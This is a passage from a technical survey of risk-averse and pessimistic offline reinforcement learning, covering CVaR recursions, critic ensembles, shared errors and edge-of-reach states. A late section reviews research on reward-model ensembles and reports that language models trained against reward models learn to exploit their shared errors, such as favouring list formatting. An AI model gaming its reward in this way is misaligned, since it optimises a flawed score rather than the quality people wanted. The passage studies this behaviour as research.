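The slow plan's lowest value is 0 and the fast plan's is −14, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The recursion instead returns 4, the lowest value in the last column. No plan reaches 4, because a driver has to choose before seeing which probabilities the adversary picked.

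Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value the recursion assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true static CVaR, so any error is optimistic. They traced the overestimate to policies whose actions depend on the risk level, and a policy that ignores the risk level has no such gap. In their worked example, which starts at an α of 0.5, the policy takes action 2 in one state when the level is at most 0.5 and action 1 when it is higher. The recursion evaluates the policy with the level held at 0.5, so the policy takes action 2. The worst half of the resulting returns comes entirely from runs through that state, which corresponds to a level of 1 there. But at level 1 the policy would take action 1, so the recursion never evaluates action 2 at that level.

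A finer grid or a better algorithm can't make one policy optimal for every α. In the same example, if the agent follows the best policy for a starting level of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, its level in that state is 0.5 in all three cases, but each policy takes a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. Hau and colleagues point out that methods that track accumulated reward don't have this flaw. Value at risk doesn't have it either, because its decomposition is a maximisation over risk levels, which can come before or after the choice of action without changing the result.

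### A recursion with rewards at every step

Tracking a target is correct but hard to combine with standard learning algorithms. In Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, the agent receives no reward until the end, when the shortfall is counted. Each update multiplies the best expected value of the next state by γ, so repeated updates shrink any bounded starting values to zero, which is useless. The correct values are unbounded, because a high enough target makes the shortfall arbitrarily large, and the recursion is guaranteed to reach them only from starting values of a special form.

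Muni and colleagues fix this by counting progress instead of the final shortfall. In terms of the remaining target a, the step's reward becomes

a₊ − (a − r)₊

where the plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. This is the amount by which r reduces the shortfall. With a target of 10 and no discounting, a reward of 40 counts as 10, because the surplus can't improve the tail, while a penalty of 100 counts in full as −100. The discounted sum of these rewards is the starting target's shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy for each target is unchanged.

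The new values never exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where r_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The update is a contraction on the space of all bounded functions (L-infinity), meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two such functions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the correct values from any bounded start. Targets beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ) need no separate treatment, so a finite grid is enough. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a grid with spacing 1 needs 201 points for each physical state.

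Muni and colleagues derive planning and Q-learning algorithms on this grid, bound the error from its spacing, and report that both algorithms learn CVaR-sensitive policies. One run covers every starting target and therefore every α, which Godbout and Durand showed is impossible for policies that are given only the risk level. The analysis of the grid assumes that rewards are never positive, though Muni and colleagues say it can be adapted to rewards that are never negative. These methods address the randomness of returns in one environment, but not how an ensemble's disagreement should pass from one step to the next.

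### Shared and independent targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues studied where to apply pessimism when each critic outputs a single number. With shared targets, the algorithm combines all the critics' estimates pessimistically and trains every critic towards the result. With independent targets, each critic trains towards r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), which uses only its own estimate, and the algorithm applies pessimism afterwards. MSG, their offline algorithm, uses independent targets and trains the policy to maximise the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

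With independent targets, each critic learns from its own value estimates, much like using one dynamics model for a whole lap. If a critic overrates a corner, that error carries back into its values for earlier corners, so the spread between critics at the start of the lap reflects their disagreements about the rest of it. Shared targets prevent each critic's errors from carrying back separately, and apply a fixed deduction at every step instead.

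Suppose a lap has 20 corners, there is no discounting, and each critic's error at each corner has a standard deviation of 1. If a critic's errors at different corners are independent, they partly cancel over the lap, and the critics' totals have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The penalty is then about 4.5 with independent targets and 20 with shared targets. If each critic makes the same error at every corner, both penalties are 20. Shared targets therefore always penalize errors as though they persisted from corner to corner, much as nested CVaR does.

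The theorem in the MSG paper makes this precise for infinitely wide neural networks that evaluate a fixed policy. Let X be the state-action pairs in the dataset, and X′ the next states paired with the policy's actions. The matrix C gives the effect of training on the predictions at X′: each entry is the amount by which one of those predictions changes when one target in the data rises by 1. Let Qᵢ⁰ be critic i's output before training. Then

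eᵢ = Qᵢ⁰(X′) − C Qᵢ⁰(X)

is the part of critic i's random starting output that a round of training leaves in its predictions at X′. Finally, K = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carries effects back through successive Bellman targets. The two approaches lead to the same mean apart from pessimism, but subtract different penalties:

- independent targets: √E[(K eᵢ)²]
- shared targets: K √E[eᵢ²]

Here E is the average over critics, and the squares and roots apply to each entry. With independent targets, each critic's errors accumulate along the trajectory before the standard deviation is taken, whereas with shared targets the standard deviation is taken first and K then accumulates it. If K has no negative entries, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, as in the lap of 20 corners.

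### How a penalty becomes a bonus

K can have negative entries because networks extrapolate. If a straight line passes through two points and extends beyond the first, lowering the second point while the first stays fixed raises the extended part of the line. A pessimistic deduction at one place can therefore increase the estimate at another.

Suppose the critics' leftover errors at two next pairs, A and B, are independent with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the row of K for A is (1, −0.6). With shared targets, the penalty for A is 1 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8. Subtracting it raises A's score by 0.8, so the agent is rewarded for its uncertainty. With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. Here it is √(1² + 0.6² × 3²), or about 2.1.

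Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily this happens with 1,000 simulated datasets. States and actions were random vectors of 30 numbers each, the critics were linear, γ was 0.5, and each dataset had five episodes of five steps. They discarded the runs in which repeated updates might diverge. Of the remaining runs, 221 had a bonus for at least one next state-action pair, a rate of at least 22%. But a bonus at one pair doesn't mean the policy's values were too high on average. The critics also had to extrapolate heavily, because they had only 25 transitions for 60 inputs.

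Shared targets did better in a second test, where a policy always moved right along a line towards a reward and the dataset had a gap in the middle. The critics' uncertainty should be high in the gap and everywhere to its left, since the policy would have to cross the gap from there, and fairly low to its right. Independent targets produced this pattern. Shared targets also gave what seemed to be a good lower bound, so they don't always fail.

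In the same test, as the networks grew wider in the way the theorem assumes, the spread between critics collapsed towards the theorem's formula and the useful pattern faded. The pattern survived in wide networks whose weights and learning rates were scaled differently. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that networks in the theorem's limit can't learn features from the data, which makes the theorem an imperfect guide to the networks people actually train.

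The theorem concerns the standard-deviation penalty, not CVaR. But in its idealised setting the critics' values are normally distributed, so CVaR across a very large ensemble is the mean minus c standard deviations. Including c in the derivation multiplies both penalties by c without changing their signs, so a shared CVaR target can produce a bonus too. The argument doesn't automatically extend to small ensembles or lopsided disagreement. Even in those cases, CVaR across independently trained critics can't exceed their mean.

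### MSG on the 2022 benchmarks

The most striking results came from antmaze, a set of tasks where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The dataset contains runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward comes at the goal, so the agent has to join pieces of different runs, and errors in the targets can propagate over many steps. The scores below are for conservative Q-learning (CQL); implicit Q-learning (IQL), the strongest earlier method on most of these tasks; and MSG with 4 and 64 critics.

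| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

These were large gains for 2022, especially in the large mazes, where few earlier methods had scored above zero. The gains are less certain for the small ensemble of 4 critics, whose score of 46.8 has a standard deviation of 14.7 and whose performance depended more on the settings. Each MSG score is for the best of eight settings, while the CQL and IQL scores are those reported by their developers.

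MSG also has a second source of pessimism, an extra loss term borrowed from CQL that lowers the scores of the policy's actions relative to those of actions in the dataset. This term was off in the best setting for the large "play" maze with 64 critics, so the pessimism there came only from the ensemble. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the term necessary when the data came only from experts, or when small deviations could make a robot fall. An ensemble trained on data without bad actions has little basis for predicting how bad one would be.

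Replacing the independent targets with shared ones, a change of two lines of code, made the agent fail completely on the medium and large mazes, with both 4 and 64 critics. This happened whether the shared target was the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On locomotion tasks with 4 critics, a shared standard-deviation penalty did worse than a single critic, while a shared minimum matched MSG. With 64 critics, performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets for the shared minimum but hardly changed for MSG.

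This is strong evidence that independent targets matter, and weaker evidence that bonuses were the cause, although the shared versions had two runs per setting compared with MSG's five on antmaze. Excessive pessimism would also explain the decline with 64 critics, as it did in REDQ when using the minimum over a larger ensemble. The comparisons measure final performance and don't show whether the shared values were too high or too low.

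### Cheaper ensembles

Sixty-four separate critics are expensive. In the MSG tests, training with them ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one, and 4 separate critics ran at about two thirds. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs that had worked well in supervised learning:

- Multi-head ensembles share one network up to its last layer, which has a separate output for each member.
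- Multi-input multi-output networks take several copies of the input at once and return one prediction for each copy.
- Batch ensembles share their main weight matrices, which each member rescales with its own small set of numbers.

With 64 members, these ran at 88%, 61% and 29% of the single critic's speed. Batch ensembles performed best of the three on the locomotion tasks. On antmaze, all three failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. One plausible reason is that members with shared weights extrapolate similarly, so they disagree too little where data are missing. If so, the extra computation for separate networks produces the differences between members that every pessimistic rule depends on.

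## When all members share the same error

Even fully separate networks can make the same mistake. Suppose five critics score a fast corner entry at 28, 30, 30, 31 and 31, but its true value is −20 because the car would roll over. All five correctly score a slow entry at 10. For any α up to 0.2, the fast entry's CVaR is 28, so a pessimistic agent drives fast and crashes. A standard-deviation penalty would prevent this only with a multiplier above 18.

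Ensemble pessimism assumes that members disagree where they are wrong. These critics are wrong by about 50 but differ from one another by at most 3.

### Common and individual error

To see how much the premise matters, write member i's score as

Qᵢ = true value + C + Dᵢ

where C is the error that all members share and Dᵢ is member i's own error. Suppose each member's total error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of C is then ρ and the variance of Dᵢ is 1 − ρ. Only Dᵢ differs between members, so with normal errors the CVaR at 0.1 across a very large ensemble is

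true value + C − 1.755 √(1 − ρ)

With independent errors, CVaR subtracts 1.76. With a correlation of 0.8, it subtracts only 0.78, although each member is just as inaccurate as before.

| Correlation ρ | Amount subtracted | Standard deviation of C | Chance that CVaR is above the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 34% |
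| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

These chances are for a single action, and an agent that picks the action with the highest score does worse. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, with ρ = 0.8 and a separate common error for each action. The highest CVaR averages 1.54 × 0.89 − 0.78 = 0.59, so the agent still overestimates the action it picks by 0.59 on average. With 100 actions, the average overestimate is 1.46.

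Choosing or weighting the members differently cannot reveal C. Adding the same number to every score shifts the mean, the minimum and the CVaR by that number and leaves the differences between members unchanged, so a common error of 2 looks the same as a common error of 0. A larger ensemble only gives a more precise estimate of the spread of Dᵢ.

A developer who knew that ρ was 0.8 everywhere could compensate with a larger penalty. The members' spread would be 0.45, so subtracting 1.76 would take a penalty of 3.9 standard deviations. The equivalent α is about one in 8,500, and using it would require thousands of single-number critics. But the ratio of error to spread can vary between states, so a multiplier that is large enough in one state may be far too small in another.

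A developer who knows the true returns can measure the ratio of the ensemble mean's squared error to the variance between members. For five members whose errors have mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.8, the squared error averages 0.84 and the variance between members averages 0.2. If the errors were independent, these averages would be 0.2 and 1. In offline learning, however, the developer can't measure this ratio for actions missing from the dataset, which matter most.

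### Why one robot needed hundreds of critics

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with SAC-N in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. SAC-N uses the minimum over N critics in both the Bellman target and the policy objective. Its average score on 18 locomotion datasets was 84.5, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning and 16.2 for ordinary SAC. Ten critics were enough for HalfCheetah, but the Hopper results used 200 to 500.

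Adding critics increases pessimism slowly. For independent normal scores, the minimum of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of 500 is 3.04 below, so using 50 times as many critics only about doubles the penalty. If a task needs hundreds of critics, their estimates probably differ too little where pessimism is needed.

An and colleagues traced the shortage to the critics' slopes, which describe how each critic's score changes as the action changes. Suppose an action consists of throttle and steering, and five critics give the same score to an action in the data. Their slopes, rescaled to length 1, point −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees away from pure throttle. One more unit of throttle raises the five scores by between 0.985 and 1. The minimum rises almost as much as the mean, so the penalty, which is the gap between them, is less than 0.01. One more unit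 of steering changes the scores by between −0.17 and 0.17, so the critics disagree much more about steering. The penalty therefore does little to discourage the policy from adding throttle, the direction in which all five scores rise.

They also proved a general limit. If the cosine similarity between any two slopes is at least 1 − ε, then in some direction the variance of the scores at distance k from the action is at most

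k² ε (N − 1) / (N d)

where d is the number of action dimensions. The proof assumes that the critics agree exactly at the starting action and are linear around it. In the throttle example the limit is 0.024, and the actual variance along the throttle direction is only 0.00004.

EDAC, their second algorithm, adds a term to the loss that penalises the critics for having similar slopes at the dataset's actions. Ideally the term would increase the variance of the slopes in the direction where the critics differ least, but that direction is slow to compute. EDAC instead increases the total variance over all directions, which equals 1 minus the squared length of the average slope. In the example this total is only 0.015.

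| Datasets | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Hopper | 200–500 | 50 |
| Walker2D, expert data | 100 | 10 |
| Walker2D, other data | 20 | 10 |

EDAC averaged 85.2, slightly above SAC-N. On Hopper, it took 31 seconds per thousand updates and used 1.8 GB of memory, while SAC with 500 critics took 44 seconds and used 5.1 GB. The gap in scores was larger on a robotic-hand task with only 5,000 recorded transitions, where SAC-N scored 9.5 with 100 critics and EDAC scored 52.1 with 20.

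The critics have to disagree much more about actions outside the dataset than about actions in it. An and colleagues also tried a term that increased the variance of the critics' scores for the dataset's actions. At its strongest setting on Walker2D with expert data, the scores had a standard deviation of 10.6 for dataset actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy's return was 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236.

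EDAC makes the critics disagree but does not detect whether they are wrong. The true value has a single slope at each action, so pushing the critics' slopes apart makes most of them wrong. The developer has to tune the weight that controls how far apart they are pushed. The selected weight was 0 on two of the three datasets of random actions, 1 or 5 on the other locomotion datasets, and between 10 and 1,000 on the robotic-hand tasks.

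### Later attempts at cheaper diversity

Chenreddy and Delage noted in 2026 that SAC-N still often needs a large ensemble to be stable. The classic way to make ensemble members differ is to train each one on a different resample of the data, but no resample will contain rollovers if the original data have none.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, draw several critics from each network. The network's last layer has a learned probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, and each draw gives another Q-value. A repulsive term pushes the draws apart at actions sampled from the current policy. EDAC instead separates the critics' slopes at dataset actions, so it affects unfamiliar actions only through extrapolation. They report better performance with fewer networks than the 10 to 50 they attribute to PBRL and SAC-N. They also prove that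 their uncertainty estimate matches the valid penalty in environments with linear transitions and rewards, but the proof doesn't cover shared errors in a deep network's features.

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whose journal version dates from 2024, share most of the weights. Each layer has one common matrix W, and member k uses

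W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ)

where v_k and s_k are the member's own vectors and ∘ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate members need 655,360 weights and this design needs 70,656. Random signs in the vectors give the members different starting points. On Hopper the method took 18 seconds per thousand updates, compared with 103 for PBRL.

The method averaged 83.6 on 15 locomotion datasets, and the paper lists EDAC at 71.2 when restricted to ten critics. With the ensemble sizes that An and colleagues chose, EDAC averages 82.9 on the same datasets, so the gain is mainly in computational efficiency. The policy's objective also rewards it for giving high probability to the dataset's actions, so the ensemble isn't the only source of caution. Batch ensembles, which share weights in the same way, failed with most settings in MSG's maze tests.

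### States at the edge of reach

A critic can learn wrong values even when all the dynamics models it learns from are accurate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned models with the exact simulator, and most of the scores collapsed.

The cause is the short rollouts that these algorithms use to limit compounding errors. Suppose the dataset covers the first 100 metres of a track, the car moves at most 10 metres per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. After four steps the car can't be beyond 140 metres, so it can reach the stretch from 140 to 150 metres only on the last step. The Bellman targets for earlier positions use the critic's scores for that stretch, but no transition in the training data starts there, so no update ever corrects those scores. If the critic mistakenly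 scores the 145-metre mark at 1,000, the error spreads to the scores for earlier positions and the policy learns to drive towards that mark.

Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. Disagreement between models can't reveal the problem, because their predictions of how the car gets there may be identical and correct. Every penalty based on model uncertainty is then zero. MOBILE, a leading earlier method, penalises model uncertainty. RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose, drops that penalty and uses the minimum over an ensemble of critics, with EDAC's diversity term. The averages below cover nine locomotion datasets.

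| | Learned models | Exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 96.7 | 38.5 |
| RAVL | 93.8 | 96.0 |

MOBILE's score fell below 20 on five of the six Hopper and Walker2D datasets, while two of the three HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

Two further tests support the explanation. In a simple two-dimensional environment, Sims and colleagues replaced the critic's values with correct ones only at edge-of-reach states. This affected 0.4% of the states in training and was enough to fix the policy. On the benchmark, they checked whether the values exploded because the models predicted rewards that were too high. Predicted rewards would have to be around 10⁸ to cause this, but they stayed below 10.

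An ensemble of critics helps here. In the simple environment, the critics' variance was much higher at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, because training had not constrained their estimates to agree there. Penalties on model uncertainty tend to be high in the same places, since both kinds of uncertainty grow with distance from the data. Sims and colleagues argue that this is why the earlier methods worked with learned models. If so, those methods become less safe as their models improve. The same would apply to 1R2R in a deterministic environment, because with exact models its ten candidate next states would be identical and reweighting them would change nothing.

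Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for this benchmark are already very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. RAVL can be combined with a penalty on model uncertainty where model errors occur alongside the problem it addresses.

### Whether disagreement measures missing data

SAC-N and RAVL both assume that critics disagree more where data are missing. Research on supervised learning has cast doubt on this assumption for large networks.

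Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied image classifiers, which output a probability for each class. They define a classifier's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, so the uncertainty of an ensemble's average prediction has two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

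For example, if one classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an uncertainty of 0.5, so disagreement contributes the remaining 0.32.

Abe and colleagues compared ordinary test images with images from a different source. Members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as the premise predicts. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore added little information about unfamiliarity beyond a single network's own uncertainty. The improvement from using an ensemble was also strongly correlated, image by image, with the improvement from using one larger network.

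This result is less damaging for critics that output a single number. Such a critic does not estimate its own uncertainty, so disagreement between ensemble members may be the only signal of it. The result applies more directly to distributional critics, although the spread of their predicted returns normally describes randomness in the environment rather than missing data.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a mathematical version of the doubt. They analyse random-feature models, simplified networks in which only the last layer learns, with more features than training examples. The members train on the same data and differ only in their random features. Let h be one member's prediction and h∞ the prediction of an infinitely wide model. Then

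h − truth = (h∞ − truth) + (h − h∞)

Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many members is exactly h∞ when training uses no regularisation. The variance between members is therefore the average square of the second term, which measures the effect of making the model wider. The variance doesn't include the first term, the common error C. They conclude that, in general, this variance has no standard statistical interpretation as uncertainty.

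Gaussian random features are an exception. With them, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of uncertainty, so a fixed multiplier could convert one into the other. Dern and colleagues argue that the features of common neural networks aren't Gaussian. The models they analyze also output zero at the start of training, while the critics in MSG's theorem start with random outputs. Part of those initial outputs remains after training, even in infinitely wide networks, so the critics have a source of disagreement that the analysis leaves out.

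Wider networks may make the problem worse. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks get wider, from simple networks to large vision models. He suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble and outputs the average of its members' predictions. If each of five critics averaged 100 independent internal predictions with a standard deviation of 1, the critics' outputs would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The CVaR penalty would shrink in proportion, but an error shared by all the internal predictions would not. Kirsch found that splitting a large network into diverse sub-models recovers some of the lost uncertainty.

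Measurements on critics answer part of this criticism. An and colleagues trained SAC-N with ten critics and found that their scores varied more for random actions than for the dataset's actions throughout training. Together with the edge-of-reach result, this shows that disagreement did distinguish familiar actions and states from unfamiliar ones in these tasks. That may be enough when someone has tuned a method's multiplier in the real environment, but it doesn't establish that the penalty is as large as the error, as the guarantees for pessimism require.

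### Reward models for language models

A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons of a language model's responses and then scores new ones. Developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If this training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. The problem has the same form as overestimation by critics, so ensembles are a natural remedy to try.

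In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they could measure the true quality of a response. When they selected the best of many sampled responses, the lowest score and the variance penalty almost eliminated overoptimisation. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, both reduced it, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. With five reward models, the lowest score is the CVaR at any α up to 0.2, so these results also support a strict CVaR over small ensembles.

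In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ways of making ensemble members differ. Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed of the final training stage. Ensembles whose members also had different pretraining seeds did better, as expected from the split between common and individual error. But they did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members shared some errors. For example, if all five models give two extra points to any answer formatted as a list, the mean, the lowest score and the CVaR all rise by two, and the language model learns to write lists.

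Caution at an earlier stage of training may not help either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, as rated by another AI model. They did this at three settings of a parameter β that keeps the trained model close to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further on maths problems to maximise the mean score of three reward models, and checked its answers. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up how much the reward models' score outgrew the true accuracy, was 31 for the least conservative version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative.

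This is weak evidence that conservatism causes hacking. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation means little. The strength of a second penalty during later training also depends on β, so the three runs differ in more than their starting points. The measure is based on the gap between the reward models' score and the accuracy, each divided by its starting value. This gap is unstable and fell to about −3 million at some steps in the least conservative run, but the measure ignores such drops because it counts only positive gaps. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, but all three versions had nearly the same entropy, which measures that variety. The proof in the appendix also implies that entropy rises with β, the opposite of what the explanation requires.

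Disagreement among the reward models did not simply increase with distance from their training data. The most conservative version's responses were slightly closer to that data than the other versions' responses, yet the reward models disagreed about them slightly more. The experiment also maximised the mean score, so a response could score well if two of the three reward models overrated it. Using the lowest score would penalise such a response, but not one that all three overrated.

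## When the lower tail is too pessimistic

Pessimism can reduce expected return even when the ensemble's forecast is correct. For the fast line, four critics predict a return of 100 and the fifth predicts 0 or 100 with equal chance, so the mean is 90. The slow line is worth 60. An agent that maximises the pooled CVaR at 0.1 chooses the slow line and gives up 30 points of expected return on every lap.

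### The case for the mean

The argument for ranking actions by the ensemble mean depends on two assumptions: the ensemble is calibrated, and the developer cares only about expected return. In a calibrated ensemble, the members are draws from a correct posterior, so each is equally likely to be true given the data. An action's expected return is then the average of the members' means, so a rule that reverses this ranking for two actions picks the worse one.

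A calibrated posterior already corrects for maximisation bias, so the bias is no objection to this argument. Suppose the true values of ten actions come from a standard normal distribution, and a critic scores each with an independent standard normal error. The highest score averages 2.18, but the action that gets it is worth only 1.09 on average. The expected value of each action, given its score, is half the score. If an agent uses these halved values, its estimate for the action it chooses averages 1.09, which matches the average value it gets.

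Training five critics from different random weights doesn't produce this halving. Averaging them removes some of the noise, but nothing pulls the average towards what was plausible before the data came in. The argument therefore supports using the ensemble mean only if training happens to reproduce the posterior, and the evidence on shared errors gives little reason to expect that.

However, poor calibration doesn't automatically make CVaR a better estimate than the mean, because an error that all the critics share raises both equally. CVaR helps when the critics that predict danger should get more than equal weight, perhaps because the data contain few crashes and most critics haven't learned to predict them. The slow line has the higher expected return only if the fast line's true chance of a 0 is above 40%. For that, the fifth critic must be right with a probability of more than 80%, far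 above the 20% that equal weighting gives it.

The premise about expected return is the weaker one in a task with crashes. A developer can include a penalty for crashes in the reward. If the fifth critic predicted −300 instead of 0, the two lines would have the same mean. But the right penalty is hard to set for some losses. Suppose a 0 means a wrecked car, and the developer has one car and wants 100 laps. Driving fast still has the higher expected total, at 8,020 against 6,000 for driving slowly. It also has a 20% chance of wrecking the car, and in the worst tenth of cases that happens on the first lap and the total is 0. A developer with spare cars might accept that risk, but this one can reasonably refuse it.

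### Offline learning without conservatism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent test of using the mean instead of the lower tail. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 dynamics models on the dataset and maximises the average return over them, with no penalty for disagreement between models. The policy takes the full history of the episode as input, so it can infer which models resemble the real environment.

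The NEUBAY paper motivates its design with a two-armed slot machine that allows 100 pulls. Arm A pays 1 point half the time, and every record in the dataset comes from arm A. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for arm B as for arm A, so an agent with a large enough penalty on disagreement always pulls arm A. NEUBAY instead tries arm B for a while and then settles on the better arm. Compared with always pulling arm A, five trial pulls lose 1.5 points on average if arm B pays 20% of the time, while staying with arm B for all 100 pulls gains an average of 30 points if it pays 80% of the time.

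In larger tasks, removing the penalty brings back overestimation. NEUBAY controls it with very long rollouts. Bellman updates along a rollout of H steps amount to the target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

where Q is the critic's estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Long rollouts thus replace the critic's errors with the model's, which Ni and colleagues argue are smaller as long as the model generalises.

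Each rollout uses one model throughout. It ends when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, and the critic then estimates the remaining return. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY adds no negative reward at that point. The networks normalise their internal features at each step, which limits how far a predicted state can move and stops errors from growing out of control. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of model disagreement on the dataset, the average locomotion score fell from 80 to 23 and the critic's values rose far above the real returns.

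The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best competing method, or the best competing model-based method for the last two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Antmaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY trails on every benchmark, though on D4RL locomotion it matches MOBILE (80.0) and beats EDAC (76.0). It sets a new best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains are statistically significant.

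NEUBAY's results depended on how widely the data ranged. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On Hopper with data from a mediocre policy, it scored 54, while the best method scored 111. This pattern fits the slot machine example, since exploring is worthwhile when the recorded behaviour is poor, but models trained on a narrow dataset of decent behaviour can easily be wrong.

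Ni and colleagues also added a penalty back. They divided the models' disagreement by its average over the dataset, multiplied the result by λ, and subtracted that from each predicted reward. The Adroit and antmaze averages leave out the tasks where NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty weight λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
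| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Antmaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

This is good evidence that a heavy penalty can hurt, but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the other settings had been tuned for λ = 0. On some datasets a penalty helped a lot, for instance raising the Hopper score from 54 to 106, but the datasets that benefited needed different values of λ.

The contribution of memory also varied. A policy that saw only the current state scored 76 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 80 with memory, 67 compared with 65 on NeoRL, and 1 compared with 43 on antmaze. Adapting during the episode therefore accounts for little of the score on the locomotion tasks. All these figures are average returns, the quantity that optimizing the mean targets, and they don't measure performance in the worst episodes. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties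 where safety is critical.

A second "pessimism-free" method, PSPO, scored higher but is more pessimistic than the label suggests. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, against 88.2 for PMDB. The reported p-value for the difference, about 0.029, is one-sided; the two-sided value is about 0.06. PhyB, which deliberately gives extra weight to the worst models, averaged 91.0 in its own tests.

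Although PSPO doesn't subtract a penalty for disagreement, it does penalise the policy for departing from the behaviour in the dataset. Removing that penalty lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by 5% to 79%. PSPO also gives more weight to those of its ten models whose predictions agree with the critic's current values, often so much that only one or two models have much influence. Weighting the models equally lowered every score too. The results therefore support combining PSPO's weighting with a constraint on the policy, and they are some evidence against using the plain ensemble mean.

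### The cost of choosing α

If neither the mean nor the extreme tail is best, the developer has to find a level α between them. Stachowicz and Levine trained RACER at a range of levels and compared final performance and the number of failures. When the agent averaged only the worst 5% of returns or less, its performance fell sharply. At about 10%, it outperformed a risk-neutral agent and had far fewer failures. Performance stayed high over a wide range of less pessimistic levels, so online training seems to tolerate an imprecise choice as long as α isn't too small.

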